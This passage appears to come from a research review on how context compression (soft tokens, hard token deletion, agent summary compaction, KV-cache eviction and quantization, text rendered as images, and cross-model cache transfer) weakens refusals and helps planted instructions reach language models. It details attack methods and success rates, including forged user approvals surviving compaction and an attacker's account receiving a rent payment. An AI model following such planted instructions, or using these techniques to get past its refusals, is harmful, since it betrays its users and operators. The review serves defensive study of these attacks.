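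In a question-answering experiment on AutoCompressors, the edits moved the compressed vectors so far that their cosine with the originals was about −0.50. Unrelated directions would have a cosine near zero, so the attack left the vectors pointing partly in the opposite direction from the originals. A model reading them would probably answer wrongly whether or not they contained any instruction.

### Adversarial information loss

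Compression causes some errors without an attacker. In *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface*, Liu and colleagues define adversarial information loss as the additional harm to the result when an attacker steers a lossy compressor, beyond the harm that ordinary compression causes. One way to write it is

$$\text{AIL}=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(M(C(x'))\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(M(C(x))\big)\big],$$

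where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the input after the attacker has altered the untrusted part, $C$ is the compressor, $M$ is the main model and $d$ measures how bad its output is.

In question answering, the stronger version of SoftCom increased the share of wrong answers more on ICAE (from 16% to 86%, or 70 percentage points) than on AutoCompressors (from 37% to 98%, or 61 points). AutoCompressors looks more vulnerable if only the error rates under attack are compared, because it already made more errors without an attack.

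The definition also covers attacks that plant no instruction. Suppose a system compresses its operator's safety rules and a web page together into a fixed number of vectors or words. An attacker who writes the page could word it so that the compressor keeps more of the page and drops a rule. Nothing the attacker wrote has to survive compression. Because the page need not contain an instruction, the attack is hard to catch by searching for one. The detectors that Liu and colleagues tried flagged fewer than 10% of the edited inputs in most settings.

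### Could the author of a web page use SoftCom?

Liu and colleagues' threat model has the attacker publish web pages, documents or descriptions of tools. SoftCom does not quite fit it. One version of the attack adds a suffix of vectors to the input, and the other alters the embeddings of the existing tokens. In most of these experiments each new vector is a weighted average of rows in the embedding table,

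$$E'=\mathrm{softmax}(Z)\,W_{\text{embed}},$$

where the attacker optimises the weights through $Z$. A blend of "light", "heavy" and several thousand other tokens is not a word that anyone can put on a web page. A further variant adds noise directly to the embeddings. A penalty keeps the noise small, but the resulting vectors still need not match any token.

To publish the attack, someone would have to replace each vector with a token and check that the result still worked. *CompressionAttack* does not describe this step. Liu and colleagues ran text-based detectors on SoftCom's edits, so they must have had a text version, but they don't explain how they produced it or whether the success rates apply to it. Rounding a vector to the nearest token can change it a lot, so I would not assume the attack would still work.

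SoftCom also needs gradients from the compressor, whereas Liu and colleagues treat the main model as closed to the attacker. But AutoCompressors and ICAE both build the compressor from the main model, so an attacker who has the compressor's weights also has most or all of the main model. With that access, the attack takes 11 to 26 seconds on a single GPU.

The soft-compression results are therefore good evidence about attackers who can set vectors before they reach the compressor, but much weaker evidence about attackers who can only write text. COMA makes a text-only attack more plausible because it needs no access to the target system, but its 71% average doesn't show how well it works on soft compressors in particular.

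Both main models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues did not test SoftCom on larger or newer models, and their results for hard compression suggest that such models could give different results.

### Hard compression and the choice of words

The hard compressors in *CompressionAttack* are Selective Context and an early version of LLMLingua, and both delete predictable words. A word's surprise in bits is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that a small language model gives it. Suppose a compressor deletes every word below 5 bits. If "titanium" has a probability of 1 in 512 in a phone's description, its surprise is 9 bits and the compressor keeps it. If an earlier phrase raises the probability to 1 in 16, the surprise falls to 4 bits and the compressor deletes the word. The main model then compares the phone with its rivals using a description that omits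 what the phone is made of.

HardCom, the attack on these compressors, searches for small edits of this kind. It misspells words, swaps in synonyms, adds punctuation or changes nearby adjectives, and uses a substitute model to estimate the effect on surprise. The edited document is still ordinary text, so an attacker could publish it. With Llama-3.1-8B as the main model, suppression succeeded 92–98% of the time and promotion 63–70%. The average success rate was 82% in the product test and 68% in question answering.

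Promotion was much more successful than under soft compression, and the gap between promotion and suppression was smaller. This makes sense if the attacker can influence individual words. The attacker can then promote a rival fairly precisely by keeping its best attributes in the shortened text, whereas moving a compressed vector usually affects many things at once.

Planted commands also worked better when the compressed output was still text. In the product test, a plain command reached 34–38%, compared with 19–24% for no attack, a gain of 14 or 15 percentage points. The gain under soft compression was one to three points. The two sets of experiments used different main models, which may explain part of the difference.

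In question answering, HardCom was less effective against newer and larger models, with an average success rate of 77% on Llama-2-7B, 66% on Llama-3-70B and 40% on Qwen3-32B. In the product test, suppression hardly fell, and was still 85–98% on Qwen3-32B. A stronger model may be able to answer a question from a damaged passage, but it is still unlikely to recommend a product whose best features are missing from the text.

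Liu and colleagues also changed the choices of agents running GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with LLMLingua as the compressor. In one case, an edited description made a coding agent select a different image-processing tool. The attack can therefore work with more capable models, but these are individual examples without a success rate. For Cursor, a commercial coding agent, the researchers had to attach the compressor themselves.

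HardCom's main experiments include no run in which the model read the edited text in full, so it is hard to say how much of its success comes from compression. Misspelling a product's best feature might hurt the product even without a compressor. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (2026), a study of image compression, has a cleaner comparison. Small changes to an image caused failures that disappeared when the researchers turned compression off. The changes disrupted the ranking used to decide which pieces of the image to keep.

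Attacks on images also work better when they are fitted to the compressor. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* reports that models using this compression look more robust than they are, because standard attacks spread their changes over parts of the image that the compressor discards. An attack aimed at the parts likely to remain was stronger. The weak results for ordinary commands in *CompressionAttack* may likewise not show how well an attacker who knows about the compressor would do.

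Compression can also work against an attacker. *SecurityLingua* (2025) uses a hard compressor designed to remove the distracting words from a jailbreak and expose the underlying request. The effect of deleting words therefore depends on which words the compressor was trained to keep, and ordinary compressors are not trained for security.

### Summaries and agent memory

Long-running agents compress their context into a more readable form. When a conversation nears the model's input limit, the agent's software asks a model to summarise it and then continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents use model-written summaries, although some first try methods that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs.

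With a summary, researchers can check separately whether the attacker's content survives, who it is attributed to, and whether the agent acts on it. *CompressionAttack* measured which target words survived hard compression, but did not do a comparable check of what the soft tokens preserved.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, tested whether planted instructions survive summarization by checking whether the summary kept the attacker's identifier, such as an account number. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while handling emails, bank records and other data. When they prompted gpt-4o-mini to preserve exact account numbers in its summaries, the identifier survived in 80% of banking cases, 65% of office-work cases and 68% of cases involving the messaging service Slack. The rate for travel was 15%,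 mainly because only two of the six attacks there had an identifier to preserve.

When Fei and colleagues lengthened conversations by adding harmless tool calls before or after the planted text, the identifier's survival rate stayed about the same or rose under the default prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Newer models kept the identifier more often than gpt-4o-mini did. In live Claude Code sessions, it survived automatic compaction 19 times out of 20.

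However, newer models usually recognised an instruction as suspicious. Across three groups of tasks, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5 kept the attacker's identifier in 220 summaries and flagged it in 219 of them. These warnings can affect later software that reads the summary. Fei and colleagues used Progent, a program that sets which actions an agent may take based on the user's request. Among summaries that kept the identifier, it appeared in Progent's permissions in 7 of 230 cases with a warning and 349 of 536 without one. To test the effect of the warning itself, they added one warning sentence to otherwise identical summaries, and the share of cases where the identifier appeared in the permissions fell from 61% to 39%.

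The warnings mostly disappeared when the attacker wrote plain data instead of an instruction. A notice that gives an account number for the rent looks much the same whether a landlord or an attacker wrote it. In one test, the user gave the landlord's real account number, and the agent then read a notice with a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions based on the user's own words never did. When a newer model wrote the permissions, the rate was still 59%. An agent running gpt-5.4-mini completed the payment in 33 of 80 trials.

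This happened because the software inserted the summary as a message from the user, as it did in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Progent treats the latest user message as the user's request, so it gave the attacker's data the user's authority. The result depends partly on the researchers having changed Progent to set permissions afresh for each request. Progent normally sets them once per session, which would protect them from the summary, but an agent restricted in this way completed only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 after the change.

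In 78 of 410 banking cases where the summary had dropped the attacker's account number, the new permissions still allowed the attacker's transfer, usually because they did not restrict the recipient. Fei and colleagues ran agents with permissive rules of this kind from banking and office work, and the agents completed the attack in 26 of 80 trials after rereading the planted text. A summary can also lose instructions that protect the user. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how compaction drops users' side constraints when no attacker is involved.

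*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) describes a way to make a planted instruction survive summarization and be attributed to the user. Before asking for a summary, some coding agents turn the whole conversation into one string and mark each speaker with a text label. An attacker can imitate the user's label inside a file or web page. Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval this way in tests of nine agents' compaction prompts and conversation formats, with 15 trials per agent. For the five agents that used text labels, 87–100% of the summaries recorded the approval as the user's own. None did for the four that stored the speaker in a separate field.

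The attack depended heavily on the imitation label. In a related test on pi, one of the five vulnerable agents, the summary attributed the same words to the user 87% of the time with the label and 6% without it. As with soft compression, an ordinary planted command usually failed, while text designed for the compression step succeeded.

Codex was among the agents with no failures in Dabirsiaghi's test, yet Fei and colleagues found that its summaries can pass on an attacker's data with the user's authority. Both results can hold because Dabirsiaghi checked whether the summary itself credited a false approval to the user, and Fei and colleagues' attack doesn't need it to. Their attack works because the software delivers the entire summary as a user message.

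Once a false approval had entered a summary, summarising again did not remove it. Dabirsiaghi ran 54 sequences of five compactions, and in each sequence the planted claim appeared in either all five summaries or none. With pi's prompt, the approval survived in all three trials at every conversation length tested, up to about 908,000 tokens, which is close to the model's input limit.

Agents acted on the false approval less often after longer conversations. In trials with a harmless test command, they ran it five times out of five after conversations of about 26,000 tokens and two times out of five after about 263,000. A real approval from the user produced the same counts, so the agents had not detected the forgery. They seem to have become more cautious about running the command when the approval was one line in a long summary. In live sessions with pi, the attack worked only about half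 the time, because the agent had often inspected the command before compaction and the summary preserved its doubts. A command designed to steal credentials never ran, even when the summary contained the false approval.

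## Does compression weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests?

Planted commands had little effect after soft compression in Liu and colleagues' tests, but models often answer harmful requests in compressed form that they refuse as text. Nguyen and Lin showed this with plain requests, without optimising the wording or the vectors.

The researchers compressed the user's entire request, so the model received vectors in place of the user's words. They tested four instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. They used ICAE to compress requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and ARC-Encoder for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

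Nguyen and Lin generated 624 prompts with another language model, half of them harmful and half harmless. In 140 cases a harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same subject, such as how to commit fraud and how the police detect it. They kept half the set for evaluation, which gave them 156 prompts of each kind. Gemma-3-27B, also a language model, judged whether each reply was a refusal. They then repeated the test on HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests. The table gives refusals of harmful requests as text and after compression:

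| Model and compressor | Held-out prompts (of 156) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 98 → 17 | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 32 → 14 | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 152 → 134 | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Encoder | 150 → 57 | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. Mistral v0.2 lost most of its refusals on every set of prompts. Llama-2 still refused 85.9% of the held-out prompts after compression, down from 97.4%. The smallest change, 5 percentage points for Mistral v0.3 on HarmBench, could be due to chance.

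The choice of prompts mattered too. Llama-3.1 lost 62% of its refusals on the held-out prompts, 43% on HarmBench and 25% on AdvBench, and Nguyen and Lin don't explain the difference. (They also describe Mistral v0.2's relative loss on HarmBench as 78%, but their own figures give 71%.)

Nguyen and Lin tested each model with only one compressor, so their results can't show whether ICAE or ARC-Encoder weakens refusals more, or whether Llama-3.1 is more fragile than Llama-2. ARC-Encoder's developers had trained it for models without instruction tuning, so Nguyen and Lin trained it further on a large collection of instructions and conversations. Those examples of an assistant answering questions may have taught the encoder to produce vectors that encourage an answer. If so, some of the loss of refusals came from the examples and not from compression itself.

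### Why a compressor might lose refusals

Nguyen and Lin attribute weaker refusals to the compressor's training, which rewards vectors for preserving the text but not for triggering a refusal. The decoder may therefore receive enough information to identify the request's topic, but not the signal that normally makes it refuse.

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability $\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$, and that $w^{\top}h+b$ equals 3 when a particular request is given as text. The probability of refusal is then about 95%. If compression lowers $w^{\top}h+b$ by 4 and changes nothing else, the probability falls to $\sigma(-1)$, or about 27%. If the decoder doesn't use the direction $w$ to restore the text, this change doesn't affect the reconstruction loss, so the loss provides no training signal to correct it.

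This explains why refusals could change, but not why they fell every time. An objective that doesn't account for refusal might just as easily produce vectors that make a model refuse too much. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to refuse more, but the two Mistral models refused only 63% and 21% of the held-out prompts as text, and both refused fewer after compression. Refusals of harmless prompts barely changed. Only Llama-2 began to refuse any, and it refused 5 of 156. One plausible reason is that these models answer by default and need a specific trigger to refuse, so compression is more likely to disrupt the trigger than to create one.

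To look for the missing signal, Nguyen and Lin fitted their refusal classifier separately at every decoder layer, using only text requests. For the two models that used ICAE, they then measured $s_\ell(x)=w_\ell^{\top}h^{\ell}(x)$, which is how far prompt $x$ points along the refusal direction at layer $\ell$. Harmful prompts that the models refused as text had positive average values at all layers. After compression, the averages became negative, and at most layers they were close to those of prompts that the models do not refuse.

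That fits the explanation, but Llama-2's average also became negative, and the model still refused 134 of the 156 compressed prompts. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that a model will answer. The measure leaves out the offset $b_\ell$, so zero is not the point at which the classifier switches its prediction. A classifier fitted on text may also misclassify activations from soft tokens, since these could differ from text in ways unrelated to refusal. Compressed harmless prompts would be a useful comparison. If they move as far along the same direction as the harmful ones, the classifier is mostly detecting the change from words to vectors.

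Nguyen and Lin's proposed repair, Memory Steering, restores many refusals by changing only the compressed vectors. This is better evidence that the decoder can still refuse.

### How far the result applies

Most systems that use soft compression compress documents but keep the user's request as text. Someone who wants harmful help therefore still has to ask for it in words, and both the model's refusal training and any text filter apply to those words. Nguyen and Lin acknowledge that most systems work this way and describe their experiment as a stress test.

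The result is more relevant to a system that compresses earlier turns of a conversation, or one where an agent passes a request to another as vectors. It may also apply when a user uploads a document that contains a harmful request and asks the model, in text, to answer it. Nguyen and Lin did not test that case, and Liu and colleagues' product test doesn't answer the question because the user's text gave the model a different task from the one in the planted command.

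A reply that isn't a refusal may still be of little use to someone with harmful aims. The judge decided only whether the model had declined, so a vague or mistaken reply would normally count as a non-refusal. Nguyen and Lin print two replies to compressed requests, both on topic but generic. When the request was about methods of blackmail, Llama-3.1 began a general outline that would tell a reader little new. Nguyen and Lin did not measure whether compressed requests get less detailed answers than requests in text. They say the requests kept their meaning, but they report no reconstruction score for these prompts.

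The most useful missing control is to decode the compressed memory back to text and give that text to the same model. Suppose the model refuses a request for help committing fraud when it is given as text, but answers it when it is compressed. If the decoded text is still a request for help committing fraud and the model refuses it, the vectors carried the request without triggering the refusal, as Nguyen and Lin argue. If the decoded text is a question about how the police detect fraud, the compressor changed the request, and the answer may be harmless. ICAE's own decoder could produce the decoded text. Running the control on all 156 prompts would show how much of the fall from 98 refusals to 17 comes from each cause.

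### Evicting parts of the KV cache

KV cache eviction compresses text that the model has already started to process. It deletes the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant, often those that receive the least attention, and the model continues with the rest.

Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, measured how one such method, FastKV, affects jailbreaks before applying their own correction to it. FastKV processes every token in the model's early layers. After a chosen layer, it passes only the tokens with the highest attention scores to later layers, a quarter of all tokens in this test. Ni and Lao tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with jailbreaks from AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write fluent adversarial prompts.

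When Llama-3.1 itself wrote the attacks, the average success rate over ten runs rose from 44.0% with the full cache to 50.6% with FastKV. When a different model, Mistral-NeMo, wrote them, the rate rose from 29.9% to 63.2%.

Ni and Lao suggest that the wording of a jailbreak draws attention away from the harmful request, so FastKV drops parts of the request and the later layers no longer have enough evidence to refuse. It isn't obvious why a model that has lost the harmful words would still give harmful help, since an earlier defence, RobustKV, evicts low-attention tokens to stop the model from acting on the request. But FastKV's early layers process the whole prompt, so the tokens that remain may still carry enough of the request for the model to answer it.

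The scoring method could also explain part of the increase. Ni and Lao describe cases where eviction leaves mostly generic phrases, and the model gives stock replies such as a list of mental-health resources. They identified refusals by looking for phrases like "I apologize", so a list without such a phrase would count as a successful jailbreak.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, found that keyword scoring can badly undercount refusals after cache eviction. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler, and kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. The keyword method counted 196 refusals with the full cache and 161 after eviction, while a trained classifier counted 198 and 199 in the same replies. A human annotator read 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with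 the classifier on 53. Most of these replies were soft refusals, in which the model gives no help but doesn't use a standard refusal phrase.

With Llama-3.2-3B, keyword refusals fell by 57 percentage points while the classifier's figure stayed at 100%. That fall is larger than the 33-point rise in Ni and Lao's Mistral-NeMo test, so the scoring method alone could in principle explain their result. It may not, because the two tests differed in what text compression could remove. Ni and Lao used jailbreaks, and FastKV could drop words from the request itself. Chen and colleagues put plain requests at the end of the prompt, where their eviction rule kept the requests and dropped mostly filler.

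By the classifier's count, refusals on the official HarmBench prompts did fall slightly, from 194 to 185 out of 200. The results also depended on the eviction method. SnapKV, which selects tokens by attention, left the keyword count of refusals unchanged on the main set of prompts. Ni and Lao cite earlier work in which SnapKV barely changed the success of two other jailbreaks. The evidence for a large loss from eviction therefore comes from one compressor, one target model and a keyword count.

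### Storing the cache with fewer bits

Quantization is another way to shrink a KV cache. It keeps every token but stores the keys and values less precisely. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested it on eleven models and scored the replies with a classifier, so their results don't depend on refusal phrases. Their main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliance when the cache uses $b$ bits per number instead of 16:

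$$\text{flip}_b=\frac{\text{requests refused at 16 bits and answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{requests refused at 16 bits}}.$$

Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at four bits. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%, so an operator who monitored only perplexity would probably have missed the problem. Llama-3.1 lost 1.7% of its refusals at three bits and 58.1% at two, while Gemma-2 lost 0.8% and 91.8%. The problem also appears in production software such as vLLM, where one of the eight-bit cache formats caused a Qwen model to lose 30.3% of its refusals.

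Xu and colleagues, like Nguyen and Lin, argue that refusal depends on a few directions that ordinary quality measures barely detect, and they also explain how quantization damages those directions. In the simplest scheme, all channels (individual dimensions) of a layer's keys share one scale. With four bits, that scale has 15 steps. If one channel varies over a range of 30, each step is 2 wide, and a channel that varies over a range of only 1 loses most or all of its variation, along with any part of the refusal signal it carried.

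They tested this by giving each channel its own scale at the layer where quantization did the most harm. In Mistral-7B, this prevented 76.9% of the refusal loss at that layer. The test supports a mechanism more strongly than Nguyen and Lin's projections do, because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect on refusals. Separate scales worked less well in other models, where the refusal signal seems to lie in the widest channels or to be spread over many layers.

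Severe quantization can also make a model worse at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones. At two bits, Yi-9B refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. Nguyen and Lin's models, by contrast, still answered nearly all harmless prompts.

### Text rendered as images

A system can also shorten a text by turning it into a picture. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, call this optical compression. Their encoder divides a page image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The first part of the encoder mostly relates patches to others in the same small area, which keeps the computation manageable. A small network then reduces the resulting 4,096 vectors to 256, and the second part relates all of those to one another. A language model receives these vectors, called vision tokens, and writes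 out the text.

Smaller images need fewer vision tokens. A page of 640 by 640 pixels takes 100, and one of 512 by 512 takes 64. Wei and colleagues tested both sizes on 100 English pages. The system recovered the text with about 97% precision when a page had up to ten times as many text tokens as vision tokens. When it had nearly 20 times as many, precision was about 60%, although only four pages were that long. Wei and colleagues suggest that older turns of a long conversation could be stored as images that shrink and blur as they age, as a form of forgetting.

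Lower resolution can weaken refusals well before the text becomes unreadable. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) put 770 harmful requests into a role-play template designed to bypass refusals. They rendered each resulting prompt as an image at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (dpi), and told ten models to answer the questions in the image. Three language models judged the replies, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases where their verdicts differed.

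At 30 dpi or below, the models couldn't read the text and the attack failed. At 200 dpi or above, they read it almost perfectly and success rates were low again. The attack worked best at resolutions in between:

| Model | Success as text | Success at worst resolution | Characters read correctly | Worst resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% | 60 dpi |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 91.2% | 60 dpi |
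| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% | 60 dpi |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 77.7% | 60 dpi |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 66.7% | 95.5% | 90 dpi |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 67.4% | 96.5% | 45 dpi |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 69.7% | 96.7% | 45 dpi |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.7% | 86.2% | 95.4% | 60 dpi |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% | 150 dpi |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 95.0% | 91.1% | 150 dpi |

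The table shows each model at its own worst resolution, so it overstates how successful an attacker would be if the operator had fixed the resolution in advance. All ten models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

The role-play template also accounts for much of the attack's success. Without it, Qwen3-VL-235B complied with none of the requests when they were given as text, 3.1% when they were given as clear images, and 11.7% at the resolution where it complied most. The figures for Doubao were 0%, 3.5% and 9.2%. Low resolution still made compliance about three or four times as frequent as with clear images, but from a low base.

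### Why would blurred text get past a refusal?

Song and colleagues propose that deciphering blurred letters takes up processing that the model would otherwise use to check whether the request is harmful, which they call cognitive overload. To test this, they trained a classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless text, then applied the classifiers to images. Clear images were classified as harmful in the early layers, but blurred ones only in later layers. This is good evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show that reading and checking compete for the same resources. The meaning of a blurred word may just take more layers to work out. If refusal depends mainly on the early layers, the delay alone would weaken it.

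Song and colleagues also tested whether small images weaken refusal because they produce fewer tokens, which gives the model less computation to work with. They padded the small images with blank space until the images produced as many tokens as the large ones. On Qwen3-VL, the attack succeeded 69.4% of the time with padding and 67.4% without it, compared with 35.1% for large, clear images. The total number of tokens therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the number of vision tokens per letter still could, because blank padding doesn't change it.

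Blurring a high-resolution image had a similar effect to lowering its resolution, raising attack success on Qwen3-VL from 8.1% to 64.9%. Noise, distortion, stray lines and covered patches raised it only to between 11.8% and 17.8%. This may mean that not every difficulty in reading is enough to produce the larger effect, but these disturbances may also have left the text easier to read than the blur did.

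Another possible, but only partial, explanation for Song and colleagues' results is that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) draws that conclusion from other visual attacks. It can't be the full explanation because, with the template, clear images were only slightly riskier than text for Qwen3-VL and much safer for Doubao, where the attack succeeded about 5% of the time with images and 17.3% with text. Low resolution doesn't help every attack, either. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) tests a different attack and reports that resolution and font made no significant difference as long as the model could read the text.

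Song and colleagues ran a test close to the control that Nguyen and Lin's experiment lacks. They told the models to transcribe the image, assess whether the text was harmful, and only then respond. The attack success rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 67.4% to 4%. The same requests succeeded 31.4% of the time as ordinary text, so turning the image back into text can't explain the whole fall. The instruction to check for harm probably explains much of it.

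Ge (2026, *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*) ran a cleaner version of this test on ordinary questions, with no safety instruction. Kimi-K3 reasoned for longer and answered less accurately when it read documents as images. Both problems went away when it received its own transcription of the documents as text. Ge did not measure refusals, but the same procedure would work for them.

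Ge's results also suggest that many systems would avoid the riskiest resolutions to stay accurate. Ge used type 14 to 20 pixels high to keep four general-purpose models reasonably accurate, which reduced input tokens by a factor of only 1.13 to 1.97. Seven of Song and colleagues' ten models were least safe at 60 or 45 dpi, where the 9-point type was 7.5 pixels high or less, about half the height of Ge's smallest type. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. But a system that kept shrinking old turns, as Wei and colleagues suggest, would eventually reach type that small.

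### What the three kinds of compression share

Compression through soft tokens, reduced KV caches or rendered text can often leave a model able to use a harmful request but less reliable at refusing it. Ordinary quality checks can miss this. In Nguyen and Lin's test, compressed models answered harmless prompts as usual, and in Xu and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B's perplexity barely changed. Most of Song and colleagues' models read over 90% of the characters correctly at the resolution where they were easiest to jailbreak.

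Compression methods differ most clearly on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. After soft compression, Mistral v0.2 failed to refuse 139 of 156 such requests, compared with 58 when it received them as text. The two image models that Song and colleagues tested without the template complied with about one request in ten at their worst resolutions. Eviction made almost no difference in Chen and colleagues' main test, according to the classifier's scores. In tests by Xu and colleagues, quantizing the cache to four bits eliminated 90.3% of a Qwen model's refusals, but the model's ability to predict ordinary text also collapsed. The models and scoring methods differ too much for a strict ranking.

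More compression doesn't always mean more risk. Images become safer again once they are too compressed for the model to read. Quantization tends to leave refusals mostly intact up to a threshold that varies by model. The pattern for soft compression is unknown because Nguyen and Lin report only one level of compression for each model.

How easily an operator can recover the text to check it also depends on the compression method. With eviction, the server normally had the full text before it deleted anything. If the text is compressed into an image, a model can transcribe it, although a separate OCR engine tested by Song and colleagues got only 67.7% of the characters right in the riskiest range of resolutions. Soft tokens from another system are the hardest to check, because the operator needs a decoder that matches the compressor.

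## What happens when one model reads the text and another answers from its cache?

In a cross-model cache transfer, a source model reads the text, a mapper converts its KV cache, and a target model answers from the result, processing only whatever comes after the transferred text. If $C_S(x)$ is the source's cache for the text $x$ and $M$ is the mapper, the target chooses each token $y_t$ of its answer from

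$$p_T\big(y_t\mid M(C_S(x)),\,y_{<t}\big)\quad\text{instead of}\quad p_T\big(y_t\mid C_T(x),\,y_{<t}\big).$$

In the coding assistant that Baser and colleagues describe, the cheaper model that reads the web page is the source and the hardened main model is the target. If someone has planted an instruction in the page, the main model receives the cheaper model's keys and values for it. Training against prompt injection changed how the main model would compute those keys and values, but the main model doesn't compute them here.

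### How a mapper learns to convert a cache

The simplest of the mappers that Baser and colleagues tested is the linear one from *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*. Its developers ran both models on 500 passages of educational web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and recorded both caches. For each part of the target's cache they picked the source layers that predicted it best and fitted a matrix of weights,

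$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the source's numbers for one token, the same row of $Y$ holds the target's, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. This is ridge regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the converted cache and the target's own while penalizing large weights. Keys also contain a rotation that marks each token's position, so the mapper removes the source's rotation before converting and applies the target's afterwards.

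A mapper between Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters drew on several source layers and explained 79% of the variance in the target's keys and 65% in its values. If the part of the values that makes the target refuse a request accounted for 1% of their variance, the mapper could lose that part completely and the fit would fall by at most one percentage point. Fit doesn't predict ordinary accuracy well either. Two pairs of models had the same fit for keys, 0.84, but when the larger model was the source, one pair kept 93% of the target's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning and the other kept 37%.

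The other three mappers pursue the same aim in different ways. One replaces the matrix with a small neural network. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheBridge*, use a much smaller set of linear maps and adjust them so that the target's attention produces nearly the same result as it would from its own cache. Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, train a small transformer called SwaT, which also works between model families that split text into different tokens. SwaT learns to reproduce the target's cache and to make the target predict the right answers. (It starts from the text's tokens in the target's vocabulary, so an operator who runs SwaT still has the text and could filter it.)

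As with soft compressors, none of these training objectives includes a term for refusing harmful requests or ignoring planted instructions. A mapper would preserve both behaviors if it reproduced the target's cache perfectly, but no real mapper is that accurate.

Speed is the reason to accept the imperfection, but the gain depends on more than the mapper. Qu and colleagues timed the whole handoff in SGLang, a widely used serving program. With the linear mapper, the handoff took about 2.8 times as long as having the target model reread 8,000 tokens, mainly because of the time spent converting and moving data. Their own system was faster than rereading, and in a simulated retail service it cut the average wait for the first token by 30–98% while completing about the same share of tasks.

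### Planted instructions and a hardened model

Baser and colleagues tested prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The conversation format has an "input" role in addition to the system and user roles, and the application puts all outside content there. In one training example, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the input, which contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Training makes a reply with the recipe more likely relative to one about yoga. The planted text appears at the start of the input in about half of the examples and at the end in the others, because a model that saw it only at the end learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's real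 request.

For the transfer test, Llama-3.2-3B read both the user's task and the untrusted text, and Meta-SecAlign-8B answered from the converted cache. The researchers used 208 tasks from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests, and planted an instruction to print one particular word, in eight variants. They also used 3,000 items from TaskTracker, where the planted task might be to write code or answer a harmful question. Each mapper came in two versions, fitted to web text (the published default) or to chats. The table gives the share of planted instructions that each model followed:

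| How the answering model got the text | AlpacaFarm, Meta-SecAlign | AlpacaFarm, undefended Llama | TaskTracker, Meta-SecAlign | TaskTracker, undefended Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read it itself | 0.4% | 34.7% | 2.1% | 24.8% |
| Linear mapper, web text | 29.7% | 41.6% | 12.4% | 20.6% |
| Linear mapper, chats | 28.1% | 38.8% | 14.6% | 25.1% |
| CacheBridge, web text | 26.2% | 40.4% | 6.8% | 11.8% |
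| CacheBridge, chats | 12.5% | 25.4% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| Neural network, web text | 27.3% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 19.2% |
| Neural network, chats | 1.9% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| SwaT, web text | 29.1% | 45.2% | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| SwaT, chats | 44.2% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 26.4% |
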